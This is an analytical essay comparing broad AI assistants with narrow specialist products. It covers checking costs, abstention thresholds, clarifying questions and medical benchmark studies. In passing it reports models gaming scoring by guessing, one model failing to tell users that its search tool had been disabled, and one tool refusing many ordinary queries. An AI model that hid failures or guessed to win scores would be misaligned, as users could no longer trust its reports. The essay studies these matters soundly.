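A user can run a piece of code, taste a sauce or read a birthday message before sending it. In such cases, even an unreliable assistant can save time. Let T be the time the task would take her alone. As before, p is the probability that the assistant is wrong and c is the cost of checking, here measured in time. If she always checks, and redoes the task herself when she finds an error, it takes her c + pT on average. The assistant saves time whenever

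c < (1 − p)T

Suppose a spreadsheet formula would take a user 30 minutes to write and 3 minutes to test against totals she already knows. If the assistant is wrong 20% of the time, and she writes the formula herself when it is, she spends 9 minutes on average. Even if it were wrong half the time, she would spend only 18 minutes. But suppose a summary of a long contract would take her an hour to write, and checking the assistant's version for important omissions takes 50 minutes because she has to read the contract anyway. With the same 20% error rate, she would spend 62 minutes on average, which is longer than writing the summary without the assistant.

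The argument is strong for the spreadsheet but weak for the contract, so it supports a broad product only if enough requests resemble the spreadsheet. OpenAI's publicity tends to feature such cases. When it released ChatGPT Work in July 2026, it invited people to try it on "a task you already know well", such as analysing a budget, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). This is sensible advice for a first trial, since the user will notice mistakes. However, people often want help because they don't know a task well, and good results on a familiar budget are limited evidence that the assistant can handle a contract they don't understand.

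The premise most likely to fail is that the user can see when something has gone wrong. The newest models are much better at telling the user about problems. When OpenAI disabled the search tool on tasks that normally need it, GPT-5.6 Sol's final answer did not mention the problem in 77.8% of cases. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 1.6% at its maximum reasoning setting and about 3% with a time limit like those dots use.

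Background work creates a different problem because the user isn't watching. Ortiz describes a new activity view where people can monitor, stop or redirect their dots' work, and dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. Approval protects the owner of the television from a refund request she didn't want, but it doesn't help her if the dot misread the price-match policy and never brought up a refund.

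### The next general model overtakes the specialist

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human knowledge of the field into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that used growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually did much better. By the same reasoning, a company that spends a year building special rules for lawyers around today's model may find that the next general model does better without those rules.

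Suppose a general assistant gets 10% of legal questions wrong and a specialised product gets 6% wrong. If the general assistant's error rate halves to 5% in a year, the specialised product will lose its advantage. Products can also be short-lived. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent replaced two narrower tools in July 2025, and OpenAI has since marked the agent's launch post as outdated.

But the calculation assumes that the specialist keeps last year's model, and this is the argument's weakest point. If the legal company also buys the new model, and its additions still remove the same share of errors, its error rate will fall from 6% to 3%. Additions lose their value only if they made up for a weakness the new model no longer has. A licensed database of court decisions or a rule against paying refunds above $100 may remain useful however good the model becomes. Finding out whether such additions reduce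 errors in practice requires direct comparisons, such as those between clinical tools and general assistants.

Sutton's essay is also about methods, and a general method can produce a narrow product. The chess programs he cites as successes for search could only play chess. His lesson is therefore a reason for a company to build on general models, but it is little reason to sell a product that accepts every request.

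OpenAI also sells narrower products. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on the company's developer conference, lists launches including specialist dots for accounting, marketing and legal work, which organisations set up centrally. Another product, Presence, runs business agents with written policies and a set of approved actions. OpenAI is most committed to breadth in its consumer product, where it also has the strongest commercial reasons for it.

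### One subscription and a billion users

People who need legal help twice a year are unlikely to pay for a legal assistant every month, but they might pay for one that also helps with recipes, homework and spreadsheets. Suppose Ana values coding help at $15 a month and legal help at $5, and Ben values them the other way round. A company that sells the two separately earns the most by charging $15 for each. Ana and Ben then buy one apiece, and the company earns $30. If it sells both together for $20, Ana and Ben each buy the bundle, the company earns $40, and each customer gets help they would otherwise have gone without. The advantage shrinks if the additional uses are expensive to run, which is one reason OpenAI's dots started on a costlier plan. In December 2026, after making them more efficient, OpenAI added them to the cheaper Plus subscription at no extra charge.

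Frequent use strengthens the product's position. Simo wanted ChatGPT to be the place people come to every day, though explicitly not the app where they spend the most time. According to the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), a dot learns its user's preferences, ways of thinking and standards as they work together. A customer who switches to a rival has to teach it all of this again, even if the rival makes fewer mistakes.

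OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from the 800 million that Simo had reported. The company also had 2.5 million business customers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The ChatGPT and Gemini figures aren't directly comparable, since a monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month.

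These numbers are good evidence that people find the assistants useful, particularly for tasks whose results they can see, but poor evidence that people trust them to the right degree. Someone who checks every answer counts as one user, and so does someone who checks none. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users asked one question a week and 1% of the answers were seriously wrong, there would be 12 million seriously wrong answers a week, but the user count would fall only to the extent that people noticed them.

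Some use also results from how a company distributes its product. OpenAI is letting businesses try dots at no extra cost until 13 January 2027, when it will turn them on by default. More people will then use dots at work, whether or not anyone has decided they are reliable enough.

Simo wrote that "consumer adoption creates brand trust", which helps OpenAI sell to businesses. This is a plausible account of how companies choose software, but the trust it describes has the low specificity that Lee and See warned about. A manager who has used ChatGPT to plan holidays for a year, with good results, has learned very little about how it would handle payroll.

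## The view that products should be narrower

Someone who has only used a product that plans holidays has no reason to expect it to run a payroll. In *Unbundling AI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2023) argued that many uses of language models might work better as separate, narrow tools like this. He distinguished the science problem, that a model may give a wrong answer, from the product problem, that exchanging text with a model may be a poor way to get a job done even when the answer is right. Scientists disagreed about whether they could solve the first problem, but companies could start on the second immediately.

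### The blank text box

In *Building AI products* (June 2024), Evans described spending an hour on India's online visa application and then asking ChatGPT about the process. Most of the points in its answer were partly or completely wrong. He admitted that the test was unfair, because models at the time couldn't be relied on for precise facts, but nothing on the screen indicated that this was a bad question to ask. He concluded that if a product has to try to answer anything, it is harder for the model to be right and for the designers to show people what to ask.

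His point about the design is easier to defend. A tax program can open with a list of the forms it handles, while a general assistant's empty text box accepts visa questions and recipe requests alike. The claim about accuracy needs more explanation, since recipe requests from other people don't make a model worse at visa questions. A narrow product can still have a lower error rate, because its developer can turn away questions the model answers badly and add safeguards that work for only one kind of task.

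Evans proposed two alternatives to the general chatbot, one of which is a product limited to a single field, with buttons and menus that make its purpose clear. The advertising group WPP, for instance, built its staff a dashboard for steering models towards a brand's tone of voice or a target audience. Staff can ask it for fifty ideas for a product but, in Evans's words, "don't ask it if you have appendicitis".

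The other alternative is to hide the model inside ordinary software, so that users see neither a prompt nor a raw reply. An accounting program might use a model to sort payments into categories, and its customers would think of this as another feature. Hiding the model is safest where mistakes are harmless or obvious, because people who don't know a model sorted their payments won't know to look for the mistakes that models make.

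Evans compares language models to electric motors, which people buy inside a drill, a washing machine or a blender. He acknowledges that the comparison has a weakness, since a general assistant might become whichever tool the user describes, while a blender can't become a drill. In *Are better models better?* (January 2025), he wrote that companies building separate AI products were betting that models wouldn't generalise that far.

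Models have improved a great deal since then, but Evans has kept to his view. In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), he pointed out that 80% of ChatGPT's users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. He argued that a better model might not help them if they couldn't think of anything to type. In his May 2026 slides, *AI eats the world*, he called chat a "terrible UX" (user experience) and doubted that AI companies could build all the apps that people would need instead. Light use is weak evidence that people can't think of anything to type, since some may have few tasks for an assistant or may not trust its answers.

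### Companies that sell narrow products

Companies that sell specialised tools make a similar case, and they have an obvious interest in it. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sells lawyers an assistant called CoCounsel Legal. In *The Next Phase of Professional AI Is Here*, the company's technology chief, Joel Hron (2026), distinguishes work that can tolerate some imprecision from work that a professional must cite and defend. He considers general-purpose AI suitable for brainstorming and routine documents, but argues that prompting alone can't make it reliable enough for legal research that shapes a case.

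Wolters Kluwer publishes UpToDate, a reference work that doctors consult while treating patients, and now sells an AI version called UpToDate Expert AI. In the company's *Building the GenAI Bridge*, chief medical officer Peter Bonis argues that clinical answers should come from resources built for the purpose, because a doctor can't tell from a summary of the whole medical literature which evidence matters for her patient.

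Fin, a customer-service company formerly called Intercom, has gone further and trained its own model. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* reports that by March 2026 this model had replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0 as the main answering model and was handling almost all of Fin's English chats and emails. The company argues that general models are more intelligent than customer service requires, so a smaller investment in the right training can produce a better and cheaper product.

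A narrow product can also run on a general model. Thomson Reuters, for example, rebuilt CoCounsel Legal on Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents (LawNext, *Thomson Reuters Opens Early Access to the Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal*, 2026). The company can therefore adopt better general models as they come out while keeping its own database.

Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, from November 2025, offers some support for narrower systems. It favours very advanced systems that "tend towards the domain specific" over unbounded ones with a high degree of autonomy. But Microsoft's concern there is keeping powerful AI under control, and it still offers Copilot for general use.

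### How narrowing could prevent errors

A developer can test a small range of requests much more thoroughly than a large one, so it is more likely to find failures it didn't know about. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 test questions, and its product gets 5% of one kind of question wrong. If the product handles ten kinds, each gets 100 tests, and the developer has a 99% chance of seeing at least one of these failures. If it handles 1,000 kinds, each gets a single test, and the chance is 5%.

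Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues describe in *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care* how Wolters Kluwer tested UpToDate Expert AI on 1,669 clinical questions, using more than 15,000 criteria written by physicians. Thomson Reuters has over 1,000 test tasks written by practising lawyers. Either set would be tiny compared with the range of things people ask ChatGPT. Even within medicine, the 1,669 questions cover 25 specialties, an average of only about 67 each, and any failures they reveal still have to be fixed.

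Curated sources address wrong and outdated facts. A general assistant that searches the web may find both last year's guideline and the current one, whereas the editors of a curated collection can remove the old one. UpToDate Expert AI retrieves documents only from UpToDate, and its developers designed it to avoid answering if it finds nothing relevant there.

The model can still add things it learned in training. Dardas and colleagues examined 15,681 claims in answers to 1,066 questions and flagged 608 (3.9%) as possibly coming from outside UpToDate, or more than one for every two answers. Some of the flagged claims were true, and the test has a background error rate of 1% to 4%, so the real figure could be anywhere from close to zero to around 3%.

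A model can also misread a good source. Evans gave ChatGPT a census document and asked it how many elevator operators the United States had in 1980. The document contained the answer and he told ChatGPT where to look, but it still got the number wrong. GPT-4o, the model he used, is long out of date, but the example shows why curation can't be a complete solution. Curation helps the software find the right page, but the model still has to read it correctly.

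Forms reduce misunderstandings. Many of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested did worse when the same instructions were reworded, and a form removes most of this variation in wording. A customer picks "refund" from a menu, enters an order number and chooses a reason, and the software can reject an impossible order number before the model receives it. Forms are less useful to people with unusual problems. Someone who has received another customer's coat may pick the closest option on the menu and end up in the wrong procedure.

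Salesforce, which sells software for building business agents, describes a compromise in its technical guide. A customer who wants to make a bank transfer can type freely, but the software checks that she has given a source account, a destination and an amount above zero. If anything is missing, the agent asks for it.

Fixed rules deal with instability and wrong actions. Salesforce warns that an agent can pass its tests and then take a different route on the same request. It recommends writing the steps that must not vary as ordinary program code. In *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script*, a post on the company's developer blog, Winkelmeyer (2025) says that refunds and loan applications are among the tasks that need such steps. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that "90% consistency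 is not okay" in industries such as finance and healthcare.

In the bank example, the software hides the transfer function from the model until the request has passed every check, including a limit on the amount. A model may fail to follow a written instruction to respect the limit, but it can't use a function it has no access to. But code also repeats a programmer's mistakes consistently. If someone enters the limit as $50,000 instead of $5,000, the check will allow every transfer between those amounts. A payment to the wrong person's account can also pass all the checks if the account exists and the amount is within the limit.

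Software can also check a reply before the user sees it, as Fin does for accuracy and safety. These checks are most dependable when they can compare the reply with a record, which a narrow product is more likely to have. A program can confirm that the refund in a message matches the order, or that a case cited in a legal brief exists. Hron notes that courts have punished lawyers for filing citations that AI had invented. A search of a complete case database would catch those, but it would miss a real case that the brief misdescribes. Finding that error takes a lawyer, or a second model that may make the same mistake as the first.

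The remaining safeguard is a human who can take over when a request is too hard for the software. Fin passes a conversation to a person when its model can't answer confidently, but no person steps in when the model is confident in a wrong answer. Human backup is easier to arrange for a narrow product because the company knows what expertise it needs. A shop can employ people who understand refunds, but OpenAI could hardly keep experts on call for every subject that 1.2 billion users might raise.

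### Where the other questions go

Narrowing can reduce a product's error rate even if none of these safeguards works, simply because the product no longer accepts the hardest questions. Suppose 80% of the requests to a broad assistant are in area A, where it is wrong 2% of the time, and 20% are in area B, where it is wrong 25% of the time. Its overall error rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 25% = 6.6%

A product confined to A, using the same model, would be wrong 2% of the time. Its developer could truthfully advertise an error rate less than a third of the broad assistant's, although it answers no question any better. But a fifth of the requests would go unanswered, and the effect on users depends on what they do next. For every 1,000 requests, 200 are in area B:

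| What happens to the 200 B questions | Wrong answers per 1,000 requests | Requests left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| The broad assistant answers them | 66 | 0 |
| Users give up | 16 | 200 |
| Users ask another general assistant, wrong 25% of the time | 66 | 0 |
| Users ask an expert, wrong 5% of the time | 26 | 0 |
| Users ask an online forum, wrong 40% of the time | 96 | 0 |

If users take all their B questions elsewhere, narrowing reduces the number of wrong answers only when the alternative is wrong less than 25% of the time. If they give up on getting answers, they avoid 50 wrong answers but lose 150 right ones. Narrowing then helps them overall if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good, which is plausible for drug doses but unlikely for recipes.

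Professionals often have access to a general assistant. Hron acknowledges that their work increasingly begins in one, and the journalist Simon Spichak reports that clinicians regularly use both specialised and general models. Many questions in B will therefore probably go to another general assistant, leaving the number of wrong answers about the same. Changing products might still make users more careful, because they would no longer judge answers in B by the assistant's good record in A.

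The table also assumes that the narrow product can tell A from B perfectly. If it answered a tenth of the B questions by mistake, it would give five more wrong answers. If it turned away 5% of the A questions, 40 people with easy requests would have to go elsewhere.

In this example, better safeguards that halved the error rate within A would prevent eight wrong answers per 1,000 requests, while turning B away would prevent up to 50. In medicine, comparisons between specialised and general products have had conflicting results. Dardas and colleagues report fewer omissions from a specialised product than from two general models, but *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, 2025) found that clinical tools may often lag behind general models.

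### What narrowing costs

Restrictions can make a product less useful even within its own field. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes a customer-service agent that the company first gave a broad instruction to be helpful. It began recommending competitors' software. Salesforce then told it never to mention another company's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Finally, the company told the agent to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. Leaving more to the model's judgement made the agent useful again but brought back some of the risk that the strict rule had removed.

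Someone also has to keep the sources, forms and rules up to date. Evans recalls that people could ask Amazon's voice assistant Alexa anything, but it could give cricket scores only because an employee had built a cricket module. Language models don't need a separate module for every answer, but curated products still take a lot of work. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market*, 7,600 expert clinicians review and develop UpToDate's content, and the company employs more than 50 physician editors. A publisher that already sells a reference work to doctors can spread this cost over its existing customers, but a start-up in a small field may not be able to afford it.

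Rules can introduce new faults. Salesforce's guide warns developers that an agent may call the same function repeatedly if the function stays available after use and the instructions don't clearly tell the agent to stop.

A label of expertise may also raise trust more than accuracy. According to Fierce Healthcare, Wolters Kluwer claimed that closing UpToDate Expert AI off from the wider web eliminates the chance of hallucination. The company's own test doesn't support a claim that strong, because it couldn't rule out that some statements came from outside UpToDate.

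Such a label can leave users worse off even if the product is more accurate. Suppose a general assistant gets 10% of a user's refund questions wrong, and a specialised legal assistant gets 6% wrong. As in the earlier example, a mistake costs her $200, and a check costs $4 and always finds the mistake. She believes the general assistant is wrong 5% of the time, so she spends $4 to check each answer. If the word "legal" leads her to believe that the specialised assistant is wrong only 1% of the time, she stops checking. She then loses $12 per question on average, three times what she spent with the less accurate product.

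## The view that a broad assistant should decline or ask when unsure

A narrow product rejects every question outside its subjects, including many that its model would have answered correctly. A broad assistant could instead accept questions on any subject, declining when it is unsure of the answer and asking for clarification when the request is unclear.

In the earlier example, area B has 200 questions, and the assistant gets 25% of them wrong. Closing the whole area avoids 50 wrong answers but loses 150 right ones. If the assistant can sort the questions by how likely it is to be right, it might put 120 in a safer group, where it gets 6 wrong, and 80 in a doubtful group, where it gets 44 wrong. Declining only the doubtful group avoids 44 wrong answers and loses 36 right ones.

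In principle, a model can avoid hallucinating altogether. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers only the questions it can look up in a database or work out with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be extremely narrow. It is harder to decline that reliably while still answering most of what people ask.

### Tests that reward guessing

The usual scoring ranks a model that guesses above an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that an honest "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer containing a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help much, since a model that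 did well on them would still score lower on the tests that developers watch most closely. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better when a search finds nothing useful.

### A stated penalty for mistakes

Their remedy is to tell the model, in the question itself, how sure it needs to be. The tester chooses a threshold t, such as 0.75. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

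q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when q is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake). A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it does better to decline. At 80%, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, so it should answer. A threshold of 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points, and a threshold of zero removes it, which makes guessing the best policy again.

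The threshold can also reflect the stakes for the user. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

Earlier versions of the American SAT exam penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want testers to add such penalties to the main tests on which developers already compete, and to state them openly. A single model can then adapt to each penalty and potentially score best under all of them, whereas with hidden penalties a cautious model will score best under some and a bold one under others.

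In the 2026 version of their work, Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers and declines if they disagree. Without any stated penalty, the safeguard had the following effects (the wrong answers are calculated from the published scores):

| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
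|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard lowered every model's score when only accuracy counted. For GPT-5, it removed 7 percentage points of right answers but also about 30 points of wrong ones. When the questions stated a one-point penalty, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, so a company choosing by score would have had a reason to adopt it.

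The models were still poor at deciding when to answer. They declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than declining every question. Newer models still guess often. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, has a hallucination rate of 59%.

### Training models to follow the threshold

Later work has tried to make models respond to a threshold. *I-CALM* (2026) states the payoffs in the prompt of a model already in use, without retraining it. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) instead trained two small open models on 30,000 questions. Each prompt included a target for how often the model's answers should be right.

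An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed, with hallucination rates staying about the same whatever the target. He and his colleagues traced the failure to a detail of the training method, which generates several replies to a question, compares each reply's score with the group's average, and divides the difference by the spread of the scores.

Suppose two of four replies are wrong and the other two are "I don't know", which scores 0. With a penalty of 1 point, the average is −0.5 and the spread is 0.5, so each wrong reply gets (−1 + 0.5)/0.5 = −1. With a penalty of 9 points, the average is −4.5 and the spread is 4.5, so each wrong reply still gets −1. Dividing by the spread removes the difference between a small penalty and a large one. Some of the difference remains in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but such groups were rare.

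He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties could then dominate the training, so the team gradually scaled down both rewards and penalties at high targets, which leaves the threshold for answering unchanged. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the smaller model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, on average across eight tests. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, so the model had learned to respond to the target but still fell short of 90%.

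Results varied greatly by subject. On competition mathematics, the larger model met its targets. On SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts, both models declined more often than versions without this training, but the answers they gave were hardly more likely to be right. The smaller model's accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 without the training. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, so the model has few correct answers to separate from wrong ones. A large commercial model knows many more of the answers, so it may gain more from the training.

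Declining to answer can also withhold useful information when only one sentence of the reply is doubtful. The method in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets a model flag individual claims as uncertain. In a long answer about the coat, the model could flag the refund deadline and still give the rest of the advice.

### Knowing which answers to doubt

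A threshold is useful only if the model has good discrimination as well as good calibration. If the assistant gave 75% confidence to each of the 200 questions in area B, it would be perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 70% would allow all 200 answers and a threshold of 80% would block them all.

The assistant that sorted the same questions into groups of 120 and 80 was right on 95% of the first group and 45% of the second. If its stated confidence matches those figures, declining to answer below any threshold between 45% and 95% will remove 44 of the 50 errors.

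Good sorting is useful even when calibration is poor. Suppose the assistant is 99% confident in the first group of answers and 90% confident in the second. It is badly overconfident about the second group, but a company that has tested it can set the cut-off at 95% and block the same 80 answers. If every answer has the same confidence, no cut-off can separate the groups. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent agents have improved less consistently at discrimination than at calibration, which is a problem for this design.

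### Asking before acting

Sometimes only the user has the missing information. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones and gets an answer about mobile phones when she meant landlines. The assistant could prevent that mistake by asking a short question, but not by knowing more facts. In the coat example, the assistant could likewise ask whether the customer bought it online or in the shop before explaining the refund rule.

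Asking becomes more important when the assistant can act on its answer. Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring greater reliability from agents with more autonomy. Programmers can review a coding assistant's work before it takes effect, which helps explain why such tools spread widely despite their mistakes. A success rate of 90% may therefore be enough for a coding assistant but not for an unattended customer-service agent.

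An agent needs to be more reliable to work without human review, and how much more depends on how good the review was. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten mistakes, an agent with a 90% success rate causes failures on only 1% of tasks. Without the reviewer, the agent would need a 99% success rate to do as well. If the reviewer catches only half the mistakes, 95% would be enough. A company that wants to remove human review should therefore measure what its reviewers were catching. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that companies could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into normal service.

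An agent can also have different amounts of autonomy for different actions. Suppose answering a question takes $1 worth of the user's time and always prevents a mistake. Before sending a refund that could lose her $200, the agent should ask if the chance of a mistake is above 0.5%. Before buying $5 of flour, it should ask only if the chance is above 20%.

As models make fewer mistakes, agents will need to ask less often. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and workplace settings and found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. But asking can't prevent every remaining mistake, because an agent won't stop to ask before an action it wrongly treats as safe. A confidence threshold has the same weakness, since it can't block a wrong answer given with high confidence.

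### What caution costs the user

People may prefer an assistant that always answers. If one product declines a fifth of their questions and a rival answers all of them fluently, the rival will seem more capable to anyone who never learns which answers were wrong. A company that made its assistant more cautious could lose customers even if it served them better.

A cautious assistant can reduce this risk by giving the part of the answer it is sure of. Kalai and colleagues' example is to give a date as "Sometime in autumn" when the exact day would be a guess. An assistant could also let users choose their own threshold, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely specify one, so the company would usually have to choose it. OpenAI's guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, it doesn't give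 the numerical values that a threshold requires.

Declining also deprives users of right answers. He and colleagues' averages imply that raising the target from 10% to 90% cut the smaller model's wrong answers from roughly 26% to 10% of all questions, and its right answers from roughly 55% to 41%. Losing 14 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 16 wrong ones is an excellent trade for drug doses but probably a bad one for recipes.

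An assistant loses far fewer right answers from its first refusals than from later ones. On competition mathematics, low confidence thresholds removed many wrong answers while the number of right answers barely changed. A company could therefore start with a modest threshold for everyday questions and reserve a strict one for subjects such as medicine. Current models may also be able to decline more often without becoming too cautious. Of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, the most cautious still attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%, although no model got more than 39% right.

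Some users will take a declined question to another assistant that guesses, as they would with a narrow product. They will at least have had a warning that this particular question is difficult, which a product that excludes the whole subject wouldn't give them.

Requests for approval have a different drawback, because people who see too many may start approving them without reading. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions a day, one of which is a mistake. If it asks about all 40 and the user reads one request in ten, she has a 10% chance of catching the mistake. If it asks about only the five riskiest actions, which include the mistake 80% of the time, and she reads all five, she has an 80% chance. Asking less often can therefore be safer, but only if the agent can tell which actions are risky.

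### How clarifying questions affect checking

Asking people even two questions can make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement displayed on the screen. For instance, a faulty recommendation might be a lock that the user could install herself, as she wanted, but that would arrive in two weeks when she needed it installed within one.

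| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The questions made people more willing to accept both correct and faulty recommendations. The gap in acceptance between the two was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people became little or no better at telling them apart. Participants who answered questions also felt less need to double-check, although their trust ratings did not differ significantly from the other group's. A company that tracked only trust and satisfaction would have missed this change.

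People were more likely to miss errors in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in one of those parts, compared with 43% of those with an error elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make a topic feel settled, or that people may look less closely at a recommendation that visibly follows their own choice. The experiment couldn't separate the two explanations.

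Asking questions helped the assistant match participants' preferences. The recommendations followed their answers, and they requested a change because of personal preference in 11% of cases, compared with 19% in the group without questions. But because the researchers fixed the number of faulty recommendations, the experiment can't show whether questions also reduce errors. If the acceptance rates in the experiment held elsewhere, people would accept fewer faulty recommendations overall as long as questions cut the assistant's error rate by more than a quarter (0.39 ÷ 0.52 = 0.75). A question that resolves an ambiguous request could plausibly do that, but asking whether the user wants to install the lock herself wouldn't correct a late delivery date.

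The participants didn't have to live with their choices, and the questions were about preferences, so the results may not carry over to requests for permission. A request to approve a $200 payment shows the user the action, and she may examine it more closely than a recommendation for a lock. Zheng and colleagues propose that when an assistant asks clarifying questions, it run extra checks on the parts of the answer it asked about, because users are most likely to miss errors there. They also suggest showing which requirements the assistant has checked, so that users don't mistake a personalised answer for a verified one.

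## Do narrower products make fewer errors?

Companies that sell specialised assistants argue that their products make fewer errors than general ones, and researchers have tested the claim in medicine, law and teaching. Their results conflict, partly because "narrow" can mean four different things. A product may accept questions from only one field, draw on a chosen set of sources, run on a model trained for the field, or have an interface and built-in instructions designed for one kind of user. UpToDate Expert AI has at least three of these features. If it beat ChatGPT on medical questions, another company couldn't tell from that result alone which feature to copy.

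### General models against clinical tools

In a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin tested UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, an assistant free for American clinicians, against three general models. An early version of the study reached the same conclusion with older models.

The team used 500 questions from MedQA, which resemble those in the US medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI built, with scoring criteria written by physicians. It also used 100 real queries that clinicians had put to NYU's private version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers to these without knowing which product had written them. Three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose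 AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* and the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the study:

| Product | MedQA, right | HealthBench, out of 100 | Real queries, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
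| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The general models led on all three sets, but by very different margins. On the exam questions, OpenEvidence got only three fewer right than Claude, while Gemini made a quarter as many mistakes as OpenEvidence, so choosing between general models mattered more than choosing between Claude and a clinical tool. On the real queries, all twelve physicians ranked the general models above both clinical tools, which did about as well as the free AI summary in Google's search results.

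The physicians found no significant difference between the six products in hallucinations or harmful content, although 100 queries are too few to reveal a small one. The clinical tools seem to have lost marks mainly for other faults. The team sorted 101 notes that physicians had written about low-scoring answers. The notes on OpenEvidence mentioned factual errors 4 times, incomplete content 15 times and disorganised writing 13 times. For the three general models combined, the counts were 7, 17 and 4. Writing a note was optional, so these aren't error rates, but they suggest that OpenEvidence's main problems were incomplete and disorganised answers.

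UpToDate's score may partly reflect caution. It refused 19% of the real queries, while OpenEvidence and the general models refused 1% to 3%. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate's other answers averaged about 3.7, close to Gemini's score. If they gave refusals a 2, those answers averaged about 3.4, still below the general models.

### What the reviewers and the companies objected to

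The study's first version relied entirely on MedQA and HealthBench, whose questions are public, so the general models might have seen them in training. One reviewer also saw "epistemic circularity" in the use of an OpenAI model to grade answers on HealthBench, which OpenAI created and on which another OpenAI model scored highest.

Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the real queries, which had never been public, and describing the physicians' ratings as their primary evidence. They also replaced the single grader with a majority vote of three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were the same general models being compared, so the reviewer remained unconvinced by the HealthBench scores.

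OpenEvidence made similar complaints in public, citing a case in which HealthBench had marked it down by 20% for omitting a particular email header. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski notes that the company had earlier advertised its perfect score on the US licensing exam, and asks whether it would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the product had done badly.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence also demanded a retraction, alleging that the NYU team had an undisclosed conflict of interest because it was building a competing product. The senior author, Eric Oermann, replied that the team had followed the disclosure rules. The makers of UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The team had published its scoring guide but only some of the 100 queries. Two outside experts Spichak interviewed still considered the real queries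 the most compelling part of the study.

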